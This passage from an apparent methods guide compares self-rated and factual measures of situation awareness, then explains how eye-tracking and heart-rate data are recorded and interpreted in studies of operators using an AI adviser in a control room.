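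Endsley brought the comparisons together in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*. As Moens and colleagues summarise it, some studies found moderate correlations between SART and factual tests, but most found no significant correlation. Results for other self-ratings were also inconsistent. If SART closely reflected what people know, significant correlations should have been common, although many of the studies could have been too small to detect a modest relationship.

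Moens and colleagues describe a study that separated knowledge from confidence more directly, using the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), in which people answer factual questions and state how sure they are of each answer. SART scores were higher among people who were more confident and lower among people who were more often right. One study is not enough to show that SART scores usually fall as accuracy rises, but the pattern fits the fighter pilots' results.

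### The overlap with workload

SART scores also depend on workload, because the formula subtracts people's ratings of the demands on their attention. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, pilots with few flying hours flew a simulator with and without a second task. The second task lowered their average SART score from 21.5 to 18.0.

Most of that drop came from demand, which rose by 4.4 points. Supply rose by 1.6 points, presumably because the pilots concentrated harder. Together, these changes lowered the score by 2.8 points, about four fifths of the total drop. The remaining 0.7 points came from a decline in understanding that was not quite significant (p = .054). The pilots may have understood slightly less, but the lower score mainly reflects that they had more to do.

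Workload can also raise a SART score, because higher ratings of arousal and concentration increase it. Moens and colleagues mention studies in which people with higher NASA-TLX scores also had higher SART scores. So researchers can't correct for the overlap by assuming that workload always lowers SART scores.

Selcon, Taylor and Koritsas compared the NASA-TLX with SART in 1991, and Salmon and colleagues cite their study as finding that the two were highly correlated. If the two are also highly correlated in another study, a SART total adds little to a NASA-TLX score from the same people. The understanding ratings could still add information, which is another reason to report them separately.

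The overlap matters in nuclear control rooms, where researchers commonly use both questionnaires. Braarud (2021), in *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, took up the question of whether the two are valid for cognitively complex work with machines. Kovesdi reports results that show which items overlap. In an earlier analysis with Joe, he had combined the items of SART and the NASA-TLX with a question about difficulty, and looked for groups of items that varied together. Two groups emerged:

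- The workload group contained SART's three demand items along with five of the six NASA-TLX items. The demand items were as closely tied to this group as Mental Demand and Effort were.
- The awareness group contained SART's supply and understanding items, together with the Performance item from the NASA-TLX. Operators who gave higher ratings for supply and understanding also tended to think they had performed better.

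SART seems to contain some information that the NASA-TLX largely lacks, but its link with self-rated performance suggests that much of that information is about how well people think they did.

Kovesdi then examined ratings from ten operators at three other plants. He calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of items varies together and normally runs from 0 to 1. It was .79 for the workload items but only .48 for the awareness items. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Kovesdi also doesn't mention reversing the Performance item, on which a high number means poor performance, and leaving it unreversed would have lowered the awareness figure. Still, the low alpha for awareness is a reason not to assume that supply and understanding form a single scale.

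A study that uses both questionnaires can leave demand to the NASA-TLX and use SART mainly for its understanding ratings.

### Why felt awareness still matters

People act on what they think they know. An operator who feels well informed may start the standby pump without further checks, while one who feels lost may call a supervisor, or follow the adviser because they have no other basis for deciding. Two operators who know equally little would score the same on a factual test, even if only one of them realises how little they know. Moens and colleagues cite work arguing that people need an accurate sense of their own awareness to monitor a system well and respond when automation fails.

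SART is also much easier to use than a factual test. It takes a couple of minutes, costs almost nothing, and needs no new questions for each job. Researchers can use it where freezing the task would be dangerous or impossible, as it is in most real work. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that military systems often have to maintain or improve their users' awareness, but testers have no single standard way to measure it. Testers can't blank a crew's screens during a live exercise, but they can give the crew a questionnaire afterwards.

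Researchers get little time with qualified people, even in simulators. The nuclear operators in Kovesdi's study worked through each scenario without interruption, filled in their questionnaires separately, and then discussed what happened. A low rating can help start such a discussion, because the operator can explain which screen or procedure confused them.

These are good reasons to collect self-ratings, but not necessarily to use SART. If a study is about confidence, a direct question such as "How sure are you that you understood what was wrong with the plant?" avoids mixing in demand and supply. Kovesdi's shorter questionnaire has one question on workload and one on awareness, followed by a list of possible causes to tick if either rating is low. SART is more useful if the researcher also wants to know about attention or compare the results with earlier SART studies. Moens and colleagues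 found no evidence on SART's reliability in the reviews they examined, so its age and popularity are not a strong argument for it.

### Measuring misplaced confidence

Pairing a self-rating with a factual test can show whether people's confidence is justified. Suppose two operators handle the pump failure with the adviser. During a freeze, each answers 15 questions and says how sure they are of each answer. Afterwards, both fill in SART.

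| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| SART score | 22 | 22 |
| Perception questions correct | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Comprehension questions correct | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Projection questions correct | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Average confidence in the comprehension and projection answers | 80% | 80% |

A study that used only SART would find these operators equally aware. Both saw what was happening, but B could rarely explain it or predict what would happen next. Both were 80% confident in their answers to the ten comprehension and projection questions, but A got 80% right and B got 20%.

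B is the more worrying of the two because B has no reason to ask for help or question the adviser. An operator with the opposite pattern, who knows a lot but feels unsure, might drop a correct diagnosis when the adviser displays a wrong one. B may need a display that shows how uncertain the diagnosis is, while the hesitant operator may need one that makes it easy to confirm what they already suspect.

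The confidence ratings make this comparison possible. A researcher can't subtract a SAGAT percentage from a SART score, because a SART score of 22 doesn't correspond to any particular number of correct answers. Without confidence ratings, the researcher can only check whether the operators who rate their understanding highest also get the most questions right. SART also covers the whole scenario, while a freeze covers one moment, so B might have worked everything out a minute after the freeze.

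Five questions per level are too few to judge an individual operator, who may have been unlucky with the questions. The pattern across operators is more informative, especially if they answer fewer questions correctly when the adviser is wrong but remain just as confident.

De Maio and Hart tried another way to compare pilots' beliefs with the facts, without stopping the task to ask about particular readings. Pilots in a helicopter simulator flew a low-level route of about 30 miles past eight waypoints and searched for parked tanks twice along the way. The pilots rated their own performance against set criteria, and the researchers compared those ratings with the simulator's records to learn what the pilots had paid attention to. De Maio and Hart considered this method highly effective.

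In the control room, the researcher could ask the operator afterwards how high the reactor temperature had climbed or how long they had taken to respond, and check the answers against the log. This method would suit a plant where nobody can freeze the process, but it relies more on memory than SAGAT does. It also covers only what the log records, so an operator could judge their response time correctly and still not know why the pump had failed.

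### Choosing a measure

Moens and colleagues suggest that researchers start with the study's purpose, then decide what they mean by awareness, and only then consider practical limits. Researchers who start with practical limits tend to choose SART because it is nearly always feasible, whether or not it fits the question.

Their review also covers ratings by trained observers, who judge awareness from behaviour such as whether someone checks a reading or warns a colleague. Observers can work from recordings and don't interrupt anyone. But they can't see what a silent operator is thinking, and they often agree less with each other about awareness than about other skills such as communication.

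| What the study needs to find out | Suitable measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| What operators knew at particular moments | SAGAT | A simulation that can stop, and questions that experts have checked |
| How quickly operators could find or recall information | SPAM | Work in which people can safely answer questions |
| How well informed operators felt | SART's understanding ratings, or a direct question about confidence | A few minutes straight after the task |
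| Whether their confidence was justified | Factual questions with a confidence rating for each answer | Scenarios in which the adviser is sometimes wrong |
| How people gather and share information in real work | Trained observers | Behaviour that observers can see or hear |

A good rule is to choose a measure that could prove the study's main claim wrong. If the claim is that an AI adviser keeps operators informed, SART is not such a measure, because operators who have learned nothing may still feel well informed. The researcher needs to ask factual questions about the situation, including some when the adviser is wrong. If SART is the only practical option, the paper should claim only that operators felt better informed.

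## Recording and interpreting eye movements

An eye tracker records where people look and how large their pupils are, many times a second, without interrupting their work. In the control room, it can show whether the operator looked at the cooling flow before starting the standby pump, which neither the NASA-TLX nor SART can show. Researchers also use eye data, especially pupil size, as a sign of workload. For studies of an AI adviser, data on where people looked is usually more useful than pupil data, because many things besides effort change pupil size.

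### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers are video cameras, either mounted near a screen or built into glasses. Software finds the pupil in each image and uses it to work out where the person is looking. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that these trackers estimate gaze direction and pupil size from an image of the eye rather than measuring either directly.

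| Measure | Definition | What researchers usually take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A period in which gaze stays on roughly the same spot | The person is taking in information there, and a longer fixation means harder processing |
| Saccade | A fast jump of the eyes from one fixation to the next | How widely and in what order the person searches |
| Dwell time | The time that gaze spends inside a marked area of the screen, such as the adviser's panel | How much attention that area gets |
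| Blink rate | Blinks per minute | Visual demand when it falls, fatigue when it rises |
| Pupil diameter | The width of the pupil, usually in millimetres | Mental effort, which widens the pupil |

Researchers call a marked part of the screen an area of interest. One visit to an area can include several fixations, so dwell time and fixation duration are different, although some papers mix them up.

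A paper should report its software settings because they affect the results. Hooge and colleagues say that the choice of method for detecting fixations matters little if the method ignores fixations shorter than about 60 milliseconds and saccades smaller than about 1 degree. With other settings, the same recording can yield more fixations or longer ones. Most software also infers blinks from gaps in the pupil signal that are neither very short nor very long, so it may count a blink when an operator briefly turns to a colleague.

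### How well eye measures track workload

Diarra, Theurel and Paty (2025), in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, reviewed 35 studies of people doing real or nearly real work. They conclude that high workload generally goes with wider pupils, fewer blinks, longer and more frequent fixations, and less predictable gaze.

The evidence for pupil size is the most consistent, though one of the surgical studies in the review found no significant effect. The fixation results are harder to generalize. In a fixed period, longer fixations normally mean fewer of them, and some of the reviewed studies did find fewer. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) cites flight simulator work in which average fixations got shorter as load increased. Whether fixations get longer or shorter probably depends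 on the task. An operator reading one difficult trend graph will look at it for longer, while one keeping up with forty alarms will jump between them.

Blink rate also depends on the type of task. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers research with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer exercise that combines several of a pilot's tasks. People blinked less during the visually demanding tasks than during a communication task, and even less when the visual tasks got harder. For a tracking task, fewer blinks went with higher ratings on every NASA-TLX scale. But according to *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (2026), blinking increases again as people tire. A high blink rate could therefore come from either easy work or fatigue.

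Combining measures seems to work better than relying on one. Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani (2025), in *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators*, reviewed 26 studies. In one of them, 20 people supervised simulated drones, and a computer model classified their workload minute by minute with 78% accuracy. The model used reaction time as well as eye data, so its accuracy can't be attributed to eye data alone.

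### From recording to result

A study of the control room adviser would go through these steps:

1. Calibrate the tracker. The operator looks at targets in known positions, and the software learns how their eye looks to the camera at each one. The researcher then checks the error with new targets, and repeats the check after breaks.
2. Mark the areas of interest, such as the recommendation, the alarm list, the flow reading and the pump current.
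3. Record a baseline while the plant is quiet, with the same screens and lighting as in the scenario.
4. Remove blinks and lost samples, along with the moments just before and after each blink, when the eyelid covers part of the pupil.
5. Choose time windows around events, such as the 30 seconds after the first alarm.
6. Calculate each measure in each window, and subtract the baseline from the pupil data.

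Areas of interest need a margin around them because gaze estimates are never exact. The tracker used in *Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers* (Yiu, Ng and colleagues, 2025) had a stated accuracy of 0.3 degrees and was about 83 cm from the participants' eyes. At that distance, the error is about 4 mm on the screen. If the operator shifts in their chair and the error grows to 1 degree, it is about 14 mm, which may be enough to confuse the flow reading with the one beside it. Hooge and colleagues recommend drawing the areas as large as possible when the display is sparse. On a crowded control room screen, researchers may need to treat neighbouring readings as one area or space them out before the study.

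With eye-tracking glasses, the picture changes whenever the operator turns their head, so the areas of interest don't stay in one place. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, assigned every fixation to an object by hand. A study with many operators should allow a lot of time for this.

Lost data can also bias a comparison. Yiu and colleagues left out three of their 31 participants because the tracker had captured less than 60% of their gaze samples. A researcher should set such a limit in advance and report the losses in each condition separately. If the adviser's panel is at the edge of the tracker's range, the tracker will lose more samples when operators look at the panel, so they will seem to look at it less than they did.

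The time windows should match the research question. An adviser may shorten the episode, which would reduce dwell time on everything, so dwell time is easier to compare as a percentage of the window than in seconds. Long windows can also hide a short response. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* (2026) reports that the pupil starts to respond within 100 to 200 milliseconds of the start of mental processing and returns quickly once it ends. A 10% rise in pupil size that lasts six seconds would average only 1% over a minute.

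### A pupil example

Suppose the operator's pupil averages 3.20 mm during the baseline and 3.52 mm in the 30 seconds after the first alarm. The change is:

- In millimetres: 3.52 − 3.20 = 0.32 mm
- As a percentage: 0.32 ÷ 3.20 = 10%

The baseline is necessary because people's pupils differ in size for reasons unrelated to the task. A colleague whose pupils average 3.60 mm throughout has wider pupils than this operator does during the alarms, but shows no response to them.

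Mistakes in cleaning the data can cause errors as large as the effect. If 5% of the samples in the alarm period are blinks and the software records them as zero, the average diameter drops from 3.52 to 3.34 mm and the rise shrinks from 10% to 4.5%. Some trackers report the pupil's area instead of its diameter. A 10% rise in diameter is a 21% rise in area, so a reader has to know which measure a paper used.

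A 10% rise means that this operator's pupils were wider during the alarms than before, not that workload was 10% higher. The cause could be effort, fear, or a change in the light. To learn whether the adviser made a difference, the researcher has to compare this rise with the same operator's rise in a matching scenario with the adviser. The researcher also has to compare the two baselines, because emotion can widen the pupil for a long time. An operator who is nervous about the new system may start with wide pupils and show a smaller rise.

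### Light and viewing angle

Light is the biggest problem for pupil measurements. The pupil narrows in bright light, and an AI adviser often adds a bright panel to a dark control room. Suppose the light from the panel narrows the operator's pupil by 0.27 mm, and the operator puts in exactly as much effort as before:

| | Baseline | Alarm period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 3.20 mm | 3.52 mm | +0.32 mm (10.0%) |
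| Adviser, panel lights up with the first alarm | 3.20 mm | 3.25 mm | +0.05 mm (1.6%) |
| Adviser, panel equally bright throughout | 2.93 mm | 3.25 mm | +0.32 mm (10.9%) |

In the middle row, the adviser appears to have removed most of the effort, although it only shone more light on the operator's face. A dark panel that replaced a bright alarm list would make the adviser appear to add effort.

Keeping the panel equally bright during the baseline solves most of this problem, as the last row shows. The percentage is still slightly higher because the same 0.32 mm is a larger share of a smaller pupil, which is a reason to report the change in millimetres when baselines differ between conditions. The example also assumes that the effects of light and effort on pupil size add up, which may not hold for large changes in brightness.

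Preventing a difference in brightness between conditions is better than correcting for it. The researcher can show a blank panel of the same brightness in the condition without the adviser, keep the room lighting constant, and block out daylight. Yiu and colleagues tested everyone in a windowless room with fixed lighting and screen brightness. Even then, the light that reaches the eye depends on which part of the screen a person looks at. To check for this, the researcher can have a few people look at the screens from both conditions without doing a task. If their pupil size differs between conditions, the screens are the cause.

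The position of the adviser's panel can also affect measured pupil size. A pupil looks narrower to the camera when the eye turns away from it, so operators who read a panel off to one side may seem to have smaller pupils. Some manufacturers correct for this, but Hooge and colleagues cite tests of two older Tobii trackers in which the correction was insufficient. They also note that the centre of the pupil can shift as the pupil narrows, and the tracker may record this as an eye movement. A bright panel, which narrows the pupil, can therefore distort the gaze data as well as the pupil data.

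Age, lack of sleep, caffeine and alcohol also affect pupil size. Comparing participants with themselves on the same day controls for most of these effects, but not for caffeine consumed between the two scenarios.

### The study of 24 drone pilots

*Assessing Mental Workload and Interface Usability in Military Pilots*, by Russo, Sarmento and colleagues, is the kind of study people cite to show that eye data and the NASA-TLX agree. Twenty-four military pilots flew a simulated drone for 30 minutes wearing eye-tracking glasses, then filled in the NASA-TLX and a usability questionnaire. Half had previous experience. The average workload score was 72.5 and the average pupil diameter was 2.95 mm.

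Russo and colleagues report that pilots with higher NASA-TLX scores had wider pupils and blinked more, while pilots who found the system more usable had narrower pupils and blinked less. They call the relationship between workload and pupil size strong and conclude that pupil size is a reliable indicator of workload. They give no correlation coefficient in the text. Readers can calculate it from the regression used to predict pupil size from NASA-TLX scores, but doing so reveals problems.

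The regression's t-statistic of 12.12 implies a correlation of about .93, which would be extraordinarily high for two such different measures. The correlation can also be calculated from the slope, a rise in pupil diameter of 0.025 mm per NASA-TLX point. Multiplying the slope by the spread of the NASA-TLX scores (13.21) and dividing by the spread of the pupil diameters (0.30) gives 1.10, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Rounding is too small to explain the difference, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

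The paper also supports its conclusion with an analysis of variance, a test of whether averages differ. It reports F = 582 and a p-value with 27 zeros after the decimal point. These values fit a comparison between two sets of 24 numbers, which seem to be the NASA-TLX scores and the pupil diameters. Such a test shows only that the average score (72.5) is larger than the average diameter (2.95), and it would have given much the same result if workload and pupil size had been unrelated.

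Even if the numbers were right, the study would have other limits. The correlation is between people, each with one overall workload score, and the paper describes no baseline correction, so it can't show that a pilot's pupils widened when that pilot's workload rose. The blink result also conflicts with most research on visual tasks. Inexperienced pilots blinked 15 times a minute and experienced ones 12, so experience may have affected both blinking and workload ratings. Until the authors publish the data or a correction, it is best not to use this study as evidence that pupil size and NASA-TLX scores agree.

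Yiu and colleagues' results give reason for more caution about using pupil diameter to measure workload. Twenty-eight people with basic knowledge of air traffic control, but no experience as controllers, watched three aircraft on a radar screen for five seconds at a time. They then matched a callsign to an aircraft, located an aircraft, or gave both its location and its heading. Everyone did all three tasks, 25 times each. NASA-TLX ratings differed significantly between the tasks, but average pupil diameter rose only from 4.07 mm in the easiest to 4.12 mm in the hardest, or about 1%, which was not significant (p = .09). The lighting was well controlled, so the pupil may not be very sensitive to differences of this kind.

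### Whether gaze shows awareness

Gaze relates to the perception level of situation awareness because people usually have to look at a reading to know it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 studies that compared bodily measures with SAGAT, SPAM or SART. Eye tracking was the most common bodily measure, and where people looked correlated with their awareness scores. Sekkati, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, also consider eye movements the most reliable bodily sign of awareness, but they rely heavily on the same 25 studies. They warn that samples were often small, sometimes under 20 people, and that few studies use a validated test of awareness.

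The best case for using gaze to measure situation awareness comes from de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*. They had 86 students watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. The gaze score was the percentage of crossings at which the student looked at the correct dial within half a second. After each 90-second video, the screen went blank and the students marked where the pointers had been.

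Students with higher gaze scores detected many more crossings (r = .78). The freeze scores correlated with detection at only .20. De Winter and colleagues concluded that eye movements are a more promising measure of awareness than SAGAT, which depends on memory and interrupts the task.

That conclusion goes too far. Looking at the right dial at the right moment was nearly the whole task, so a high correlation is not surprising. The freeze questions asked about pointer positions that the students had no reason to remember. They got 58% right when guessing would have given 50%, and scores so close to chance can't predict much. An operator who understands why the cooling flow is dropping has a better reason to remember it.

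In the same experiment, students often looked at a dial without responding to it. For individual crossings, the correlation between looking and responding was only .31. When students looked at the right dial in time, they failed to press the key 39% of the time. When they didn't look, they pressed it 28% of the time, perhaps because they saw the pointer from the corner of their eye or were responding to another dial.

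Grundgeiger and colleagues compared gaze with situation awareness in a more realistic task. Sixty-one anaesthesiologists put a breathing tube into a dummy patient while its heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and only 13 noticed the drop. The doctors spent over 90% of this phase looking at the patient and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. Those who looked at the equipment more did better on questions about the alarm and the patient's readings, but the correlation was .26, so gaze explained only about 7% of the variance in their scores.

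Even that may overstate the link. Time spent looking at the monitoring equipment correlated more strongly (.35) with noticing unrelated things in the room, such as a change in the wall clock. Some doctors may have looked up more often and so noticed more of everything. Others could have heard the heart rate drop without looking.

Grundgeiger and colleagues also compared each doctor's gaze with a model of where an ideal doctor would look, based on how often the information in each area changes and how much it matters. Doctors whose gaze matched the model more closely had slightly better perception scores (.26 again), but the degree of match did not distinguish the 16 doctors whom an expert judged to be aware of the patient's overall condition from the other 45. A model like this could still help a plant decide in advance which readings an operator should check.

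More fixations can accompany lower situation awareness scores. In Yiu and colleagues' experiment, people made more fixations in the two harder tasks, but their SAGAT scores fell from 93% to 65% and 71%. Differences between the questions probably explain part of the drop, since picking one of four callsigns is easier than clicking on an exact position. Even so, it would have been wrong to treat the extra fixations as a sign of better awareness.

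Studies that compare gaze only with SART share SART's weaknesses. Jiang, Chen and Kang (2021), in *Correlation Evaluation of Pilots' Situation Awareness in Bridge Simulations via Eye-Tracking Technology*, found that gaze patterns differed between ship pilots with high and low SART scores, but they studied only 13 pilots.

### What a long look means

An operator who looks at the flow reading for four seconds may be working out why it is falling, wondering what the number means, or thinking about something else. The tracker records the same thing in all three cases. Hooge and colleagues note that people look longer at things they like, but also at things that are hard to see or understand. So if operators spend longer looking at a new display, its designer can't tell from this whether the display is engaging or confusing.

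The order in which an operator looks at things often helps the researcher interpret the eye movements. An operator who looks at the flow, then the pump current, then the temperature is probably testing an explanation, while one who goes back and forth between the flow reading and its label may not understand the reading. The researcher can also replay the recording with the gaze marked on it and ask the operator, "What were you trying to find out here?"

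*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* argues that a pilot may look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it, and may be aware of information without having looked at it. Both points also apply here. In the control room, an operator may know the flow without looking at it because a colleague called it out or an alarm tone revealed it.

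### Checking the evidence behind a recommendation

Gaze is especially useful in studies of decision support because it can show whether people look at the evidence for a recommendation or only at the recommendation. Suppose two operators both start the standby pump 20 seconds after the adviser recommends it:

| In those 20 seconds | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time on the recommendation | 8 s | 15 s |
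| Dwell time on the flow reading and pump current | 7 s | 0 s |
| Dwell time elsewhere | 5 s | 5 s |
| Moves between the recommendation and those readings | 5 | 0 |

A and B have the same action log, but A probably compared the diagnosis with the plant and B probably did not. Before concluding that B relied on the adviser, the researcher should check where B looked before the recommendation appeared. B may have already studied both readings, found the fault, and used the adviser only to confirm it.

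The researcher needs to define what counts as a check before seeing the data. One reasonable definition is at least one fixation on the pump current between the first alarm and the operator's decision. Looks after the decision don't count, because by then the operator is watching to see whether the repair worked. If the adviser highlights the pump current or displays a copy of it, the researcher should record looks at the copy separately, because reading a number the adviser has selected is a weaker check than finding it on the plant's own display.

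The average time to first look can mislead because it leaves out people who never look. If 12 of 50 operators look at the pump current after an average of two seconds and the other 38 never look, the average is still two seconds. Hooge and colleagues describe a better measure, the time by which half of all participants have looked at an area. In this example there is no such time because most operators never looked, which is the important result. The share of operators who looked at all, here 24%, is even easier to understand.

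Gaze data are better evidence that an operator didn't check a reading than that they did. If the tracker was working well and an operator never looked at the pump current, and nobody told them what it was, they can't have compared it with the diagnosis. If they did look, the researcher still has to find out how they interpreted it, for example with the SPAM question about whether the current fits the diagnosis. An operator who looks at a reading that contradicts the adviser's wrong advice, and still accepts the advice, has either not understood the reading or trusted the adviser over it. Studies described later have recorded gaze under correct and incorrect AI advice, and the control room experiment also recorded operators' eye movements.

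## Recording and interpreting heart rate

The heart usually beats faster when people work hard or feel under pressure, and researchers can record it throughout a task without interrupting anyone. Most of the real-world workload studies that Diarra and colleagues reviewed used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But the heart also speeds up when people talk, stand up or get excited, so researchers have to keep these factors equal before they can link a change in heart rate to workload.

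### How effort and stress reach the heart

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control, acts on the heart through two branches. The sympathetic branch speeds the heart up, and the parasympathetic branch slows it down through the vagus nerve.

In *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024) give the example of a typical 40-year-old. Without input from either branch of the autonomic nervous system, this person's heart would beat every 600 milliseconds (ms), or 100 times a minute. At rest, the sympathetic branch shortens the interval by about 35 ms and the parasympathetic branch lengthens it by about 280 ms, giving 845 ms, or 71 beats a minute. The heart can therefore speed up a good deal just because the parasympathetic branch becomes less active.

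Under stress, sympathetic activity often rises while parasympathetic activity falls. But the two can also rise or fall together, or one can change alone. Heart rate by itself doesn't show which of these happened.

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between successive beats. Much of it comes from breathing, because the heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows down as they breathe out. The parasympathetic branch can produce this rhythm because it affects the heart within a beat or so, while the sympathetic branch takes almost two seconds, which is too slow to follow each breath. Fast variability therefore mainly reflects parasympathetic activity.

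Heart rate and its variability can change separately. If an alarm increases only sympathetic activity, the operator's heart speeds up but its fast variability may hardly change. If the operator starts to breathe faster, the fast variability may fall with little change in average heart rate.

### The measures and a five-beat example

The basic measurement is the interval between beats, in milliseconds. Dividing 60,000 by the interval gives the heart rate in beats per minute. Quigley and colleagues generally prefer intervals for studying the nervous system's effects, because intervals change more nearly in proportion to parasympathetic activity. The choice can matter when people start from different heart rates. A rise from 60 to 70 beats per minute shortens the interval by 143 ms, but a rise from 90 to 100 shortens it by only 67 ms.

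RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences, measures how much each interval differs from the next:

RMSSD = √(sum of squared differences between successive intervals ÷ number of differences)

Suppose the control room operator's heart beats five times, which gives four intervals: 800, 840, 810 and 830 ms.

1. The differences between successive intervals are +40, −30 and +20 ms.
2. Their squares are 1,600, 900 and 400, which add up to 2,900.
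3. Dividing by the three differences gives 967.
4. The square root is 31 ms, which is the RMSSD.

The average interval is 820 ms, or 73 beats a minute. Two other sets of intervals show how heart rate and RMSSD can come apart:

| Intervals (ms) | Heart rate | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|
| 800, 840, 810, 830 | 73 | 31 ms |
| 700, 740, 710, 730 | 83 | 31 ms |
| 815, 825, 815, 825 | 73 | 10 ms |

In practice, calculating RMSSD requires many more beats. Another common measure, SDNN, is the standard deviation of all the intervals between normal heartbeats, so it also includes slower changes in heart rate.

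Frequency measures divide heart rate variability into rhythms of different speeds. High-frequency power is the amount of variation at about 0.12 to 0.40 cycles per second, which corresponds to 7 to 24 breaths a minute. Low-frequency power is the amount at about 0.05 to 0.12 cycles per second.

Quigley and colleagues advise against treating the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power as the balance between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches. Many papers do this and interpret a higher ratio as more stress. But both branches contribute to low-frequency power, and they don't always work in opposition, so a higher ratio alone is weak evidence of stress.

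### From recording to result

A study of the control room adviser could go through these steps:

1. Attach three electrodes to the operator's torso, for example below the right collarbone and on the lower ribs on each side. Quigley and colleagues recommend 1,000 samples a second, which times each beat to within 1 ms.
2. Record a baseline of about five minutes while the operator sits quietly in the chair they will use for the task.
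3. Let software find the beats, then check them by eye and correct the errors.
4. Cut windows of equal length from each condition.
5. Calculate the measures for each window, and compare them with the operator's own baseline.

Free software can do most of the calculation, and Pham, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Heart Rate Variability in Psychology*, provide a tutorial.

Errors in detecting beats, called artefacts, distort heart rate variability much more than heart rate. Suppose a two-minute recording has an average interval of 820 ms between beats and an RMSSD of 31 ms. If the software misses one beat, two normal intervals become one of about 1,640 ms. The measured heart rate drops by about half a beat per minute, but the RMSSD rises to roughly 100 ms.

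If the software has counted an extra beat, the researcher can add the two short intervals back together. If it has missed a beat, the researcher can estimate the beat's position from the beats around it, though finding it in the original trace is best. Some people also have genuine irregular beats, which need separate treatment. A paper should report how many beats the researchers corrected in each condition, because more corrections in one condition could create a difference in variability between conditions.

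The minimum recording length depends on the measure. Quigley and colleagues recommend recording at least ten cycles of the slowest rhythm in the band, and the two frequency figures below follow from this recommendation.

| Measure | Minimum recording |
|---|---|
| Average interval or heart rate | No fixed minimum, and a few seconds can be enough for a brief event |
| RMSSD | About one minute at rest, though five minutes is traditional |
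| High-frequency power | About 1 minute 25 seconds |
| Low-frequency power | About 3 minutes 20 seconds |

The figure for RMSSD comes from studies, cited in *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, in which one-minute recordings agreed closely with longer ones. The participants were resting, so a minute may not be enough during a task. For frequency measures, *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* gives a longer minimum of five minutes without artefacts.

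These limits are a problem for short emergencies such as the failed pump, where the operator has at most six minutes and may need only two. Average heart rate is the safest measure for episodes this short. Variability also tends to increase with the length of the recording, so researchers shouldn't compare variability in a six-minute episode without the adviser with variability in a two-minute episode with it.

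Correcting for the baseline can reverse a result. Suppose the operator's average interval between heartbeats falls from 850 ms at rest to 730 ms during the alarms without the adviser, and from 800 to 710 ms with it. With the adviser, the heart beats faster during the alarms (85 beats a minute against 82), but the interval changes less from rest (90 ms against 120 ms). The adviser may have made the alarms less stressful, or, as with pupil size, nervousness about the new system may have raised the resting heart rate. The researcher should report the baselines as well as the changes.

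### Chest electrodes or a wrist sensor

Wrist sensors are more comfortable than electrodes and quicker to put on. They shine light into the skin and detect the pulse of blood that follows each heartbeat, a method called photoplethysmography. The pulse has a rounder peak than the ECG signal, so it is harder to time exactly, and changes in the blood vessels can shift or reshape it. Small timing errors mostly cancel out in an average over many beats, but they directly affect RMSSD because it depends on differences between neighbouring intervals.

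*Biostrap Kairos Wristband Versus Electrocardiography for Resting Heart Rate Variability Assessment* (Flatt, Blalock and colleagues, 2025) compared a wristband with an ECG in about 30 young adults. Agreement was excellent for heart rate but poor for low- and high-frequency power, even though the participants were at rest.

*An observational study of the reliability and concurrent validity of heart rate* devices in athletes compared RMSSD from a chest strap and an optical sensor with RMSSD from an ECG. The average error was about 2% for the strap and 17% for the optical sensor. The optical sensor read 3 ms too low on average, but most of its individual errors fell between 30 ms too low and 24 ms too high. For an operator with an RMSSD of 31 ms, an error that large could hide any effect of the adviser.

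A meta-analysis by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability*, looks more favourable to optical sensors. Across eight studies, average RMSSD from optical sensors differed from the ECG average by about 0.19 standard deviations. But this figure compares group averages, in which individual errors can cancel out. Most of the recordings were also made at rest, and Xu and colleagues warn against treating the two methods as interchangeable.

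Movement makes optical sensors less accurate. In *Quality in Question*, Sinichi and colleagues (2025) tested four optical sensors on 40 people during activities including sitting, mental arithmetic, walking and cycling. According to Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements*, agreement with the ECG was limited, especially during movement, and the research-grade wristband did no better than the consumer devices. In Brandebusemeyer and colleagues' own experiments, wearable sensors detected large changes between activities but were less sensitive to differences between easier and harder memory tasks.

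A study that needs heart rate variability should use an ECG. A wrist sensor is reasonable for measuring a seated operator's average heart rate, preferably worn on the arm that isn't using the mouse. If the AI adviser has a touch screen, operators may move their wrists more when using it, which may make the sensor less accurate in that condition than in the one it is compared with.

Chest straps are a good compromise, but their readings also need checking. *A Systematic Review of Chest-Worn Sensors in Cardiac Assessment* describes a test in which a strap's heart rate readings agreed almost perfectly with the reference (.99, compared with .80 for the best wrist device). In another test, a strap misclassified 6.6% of beats during a memory task.

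### What else changes the heart

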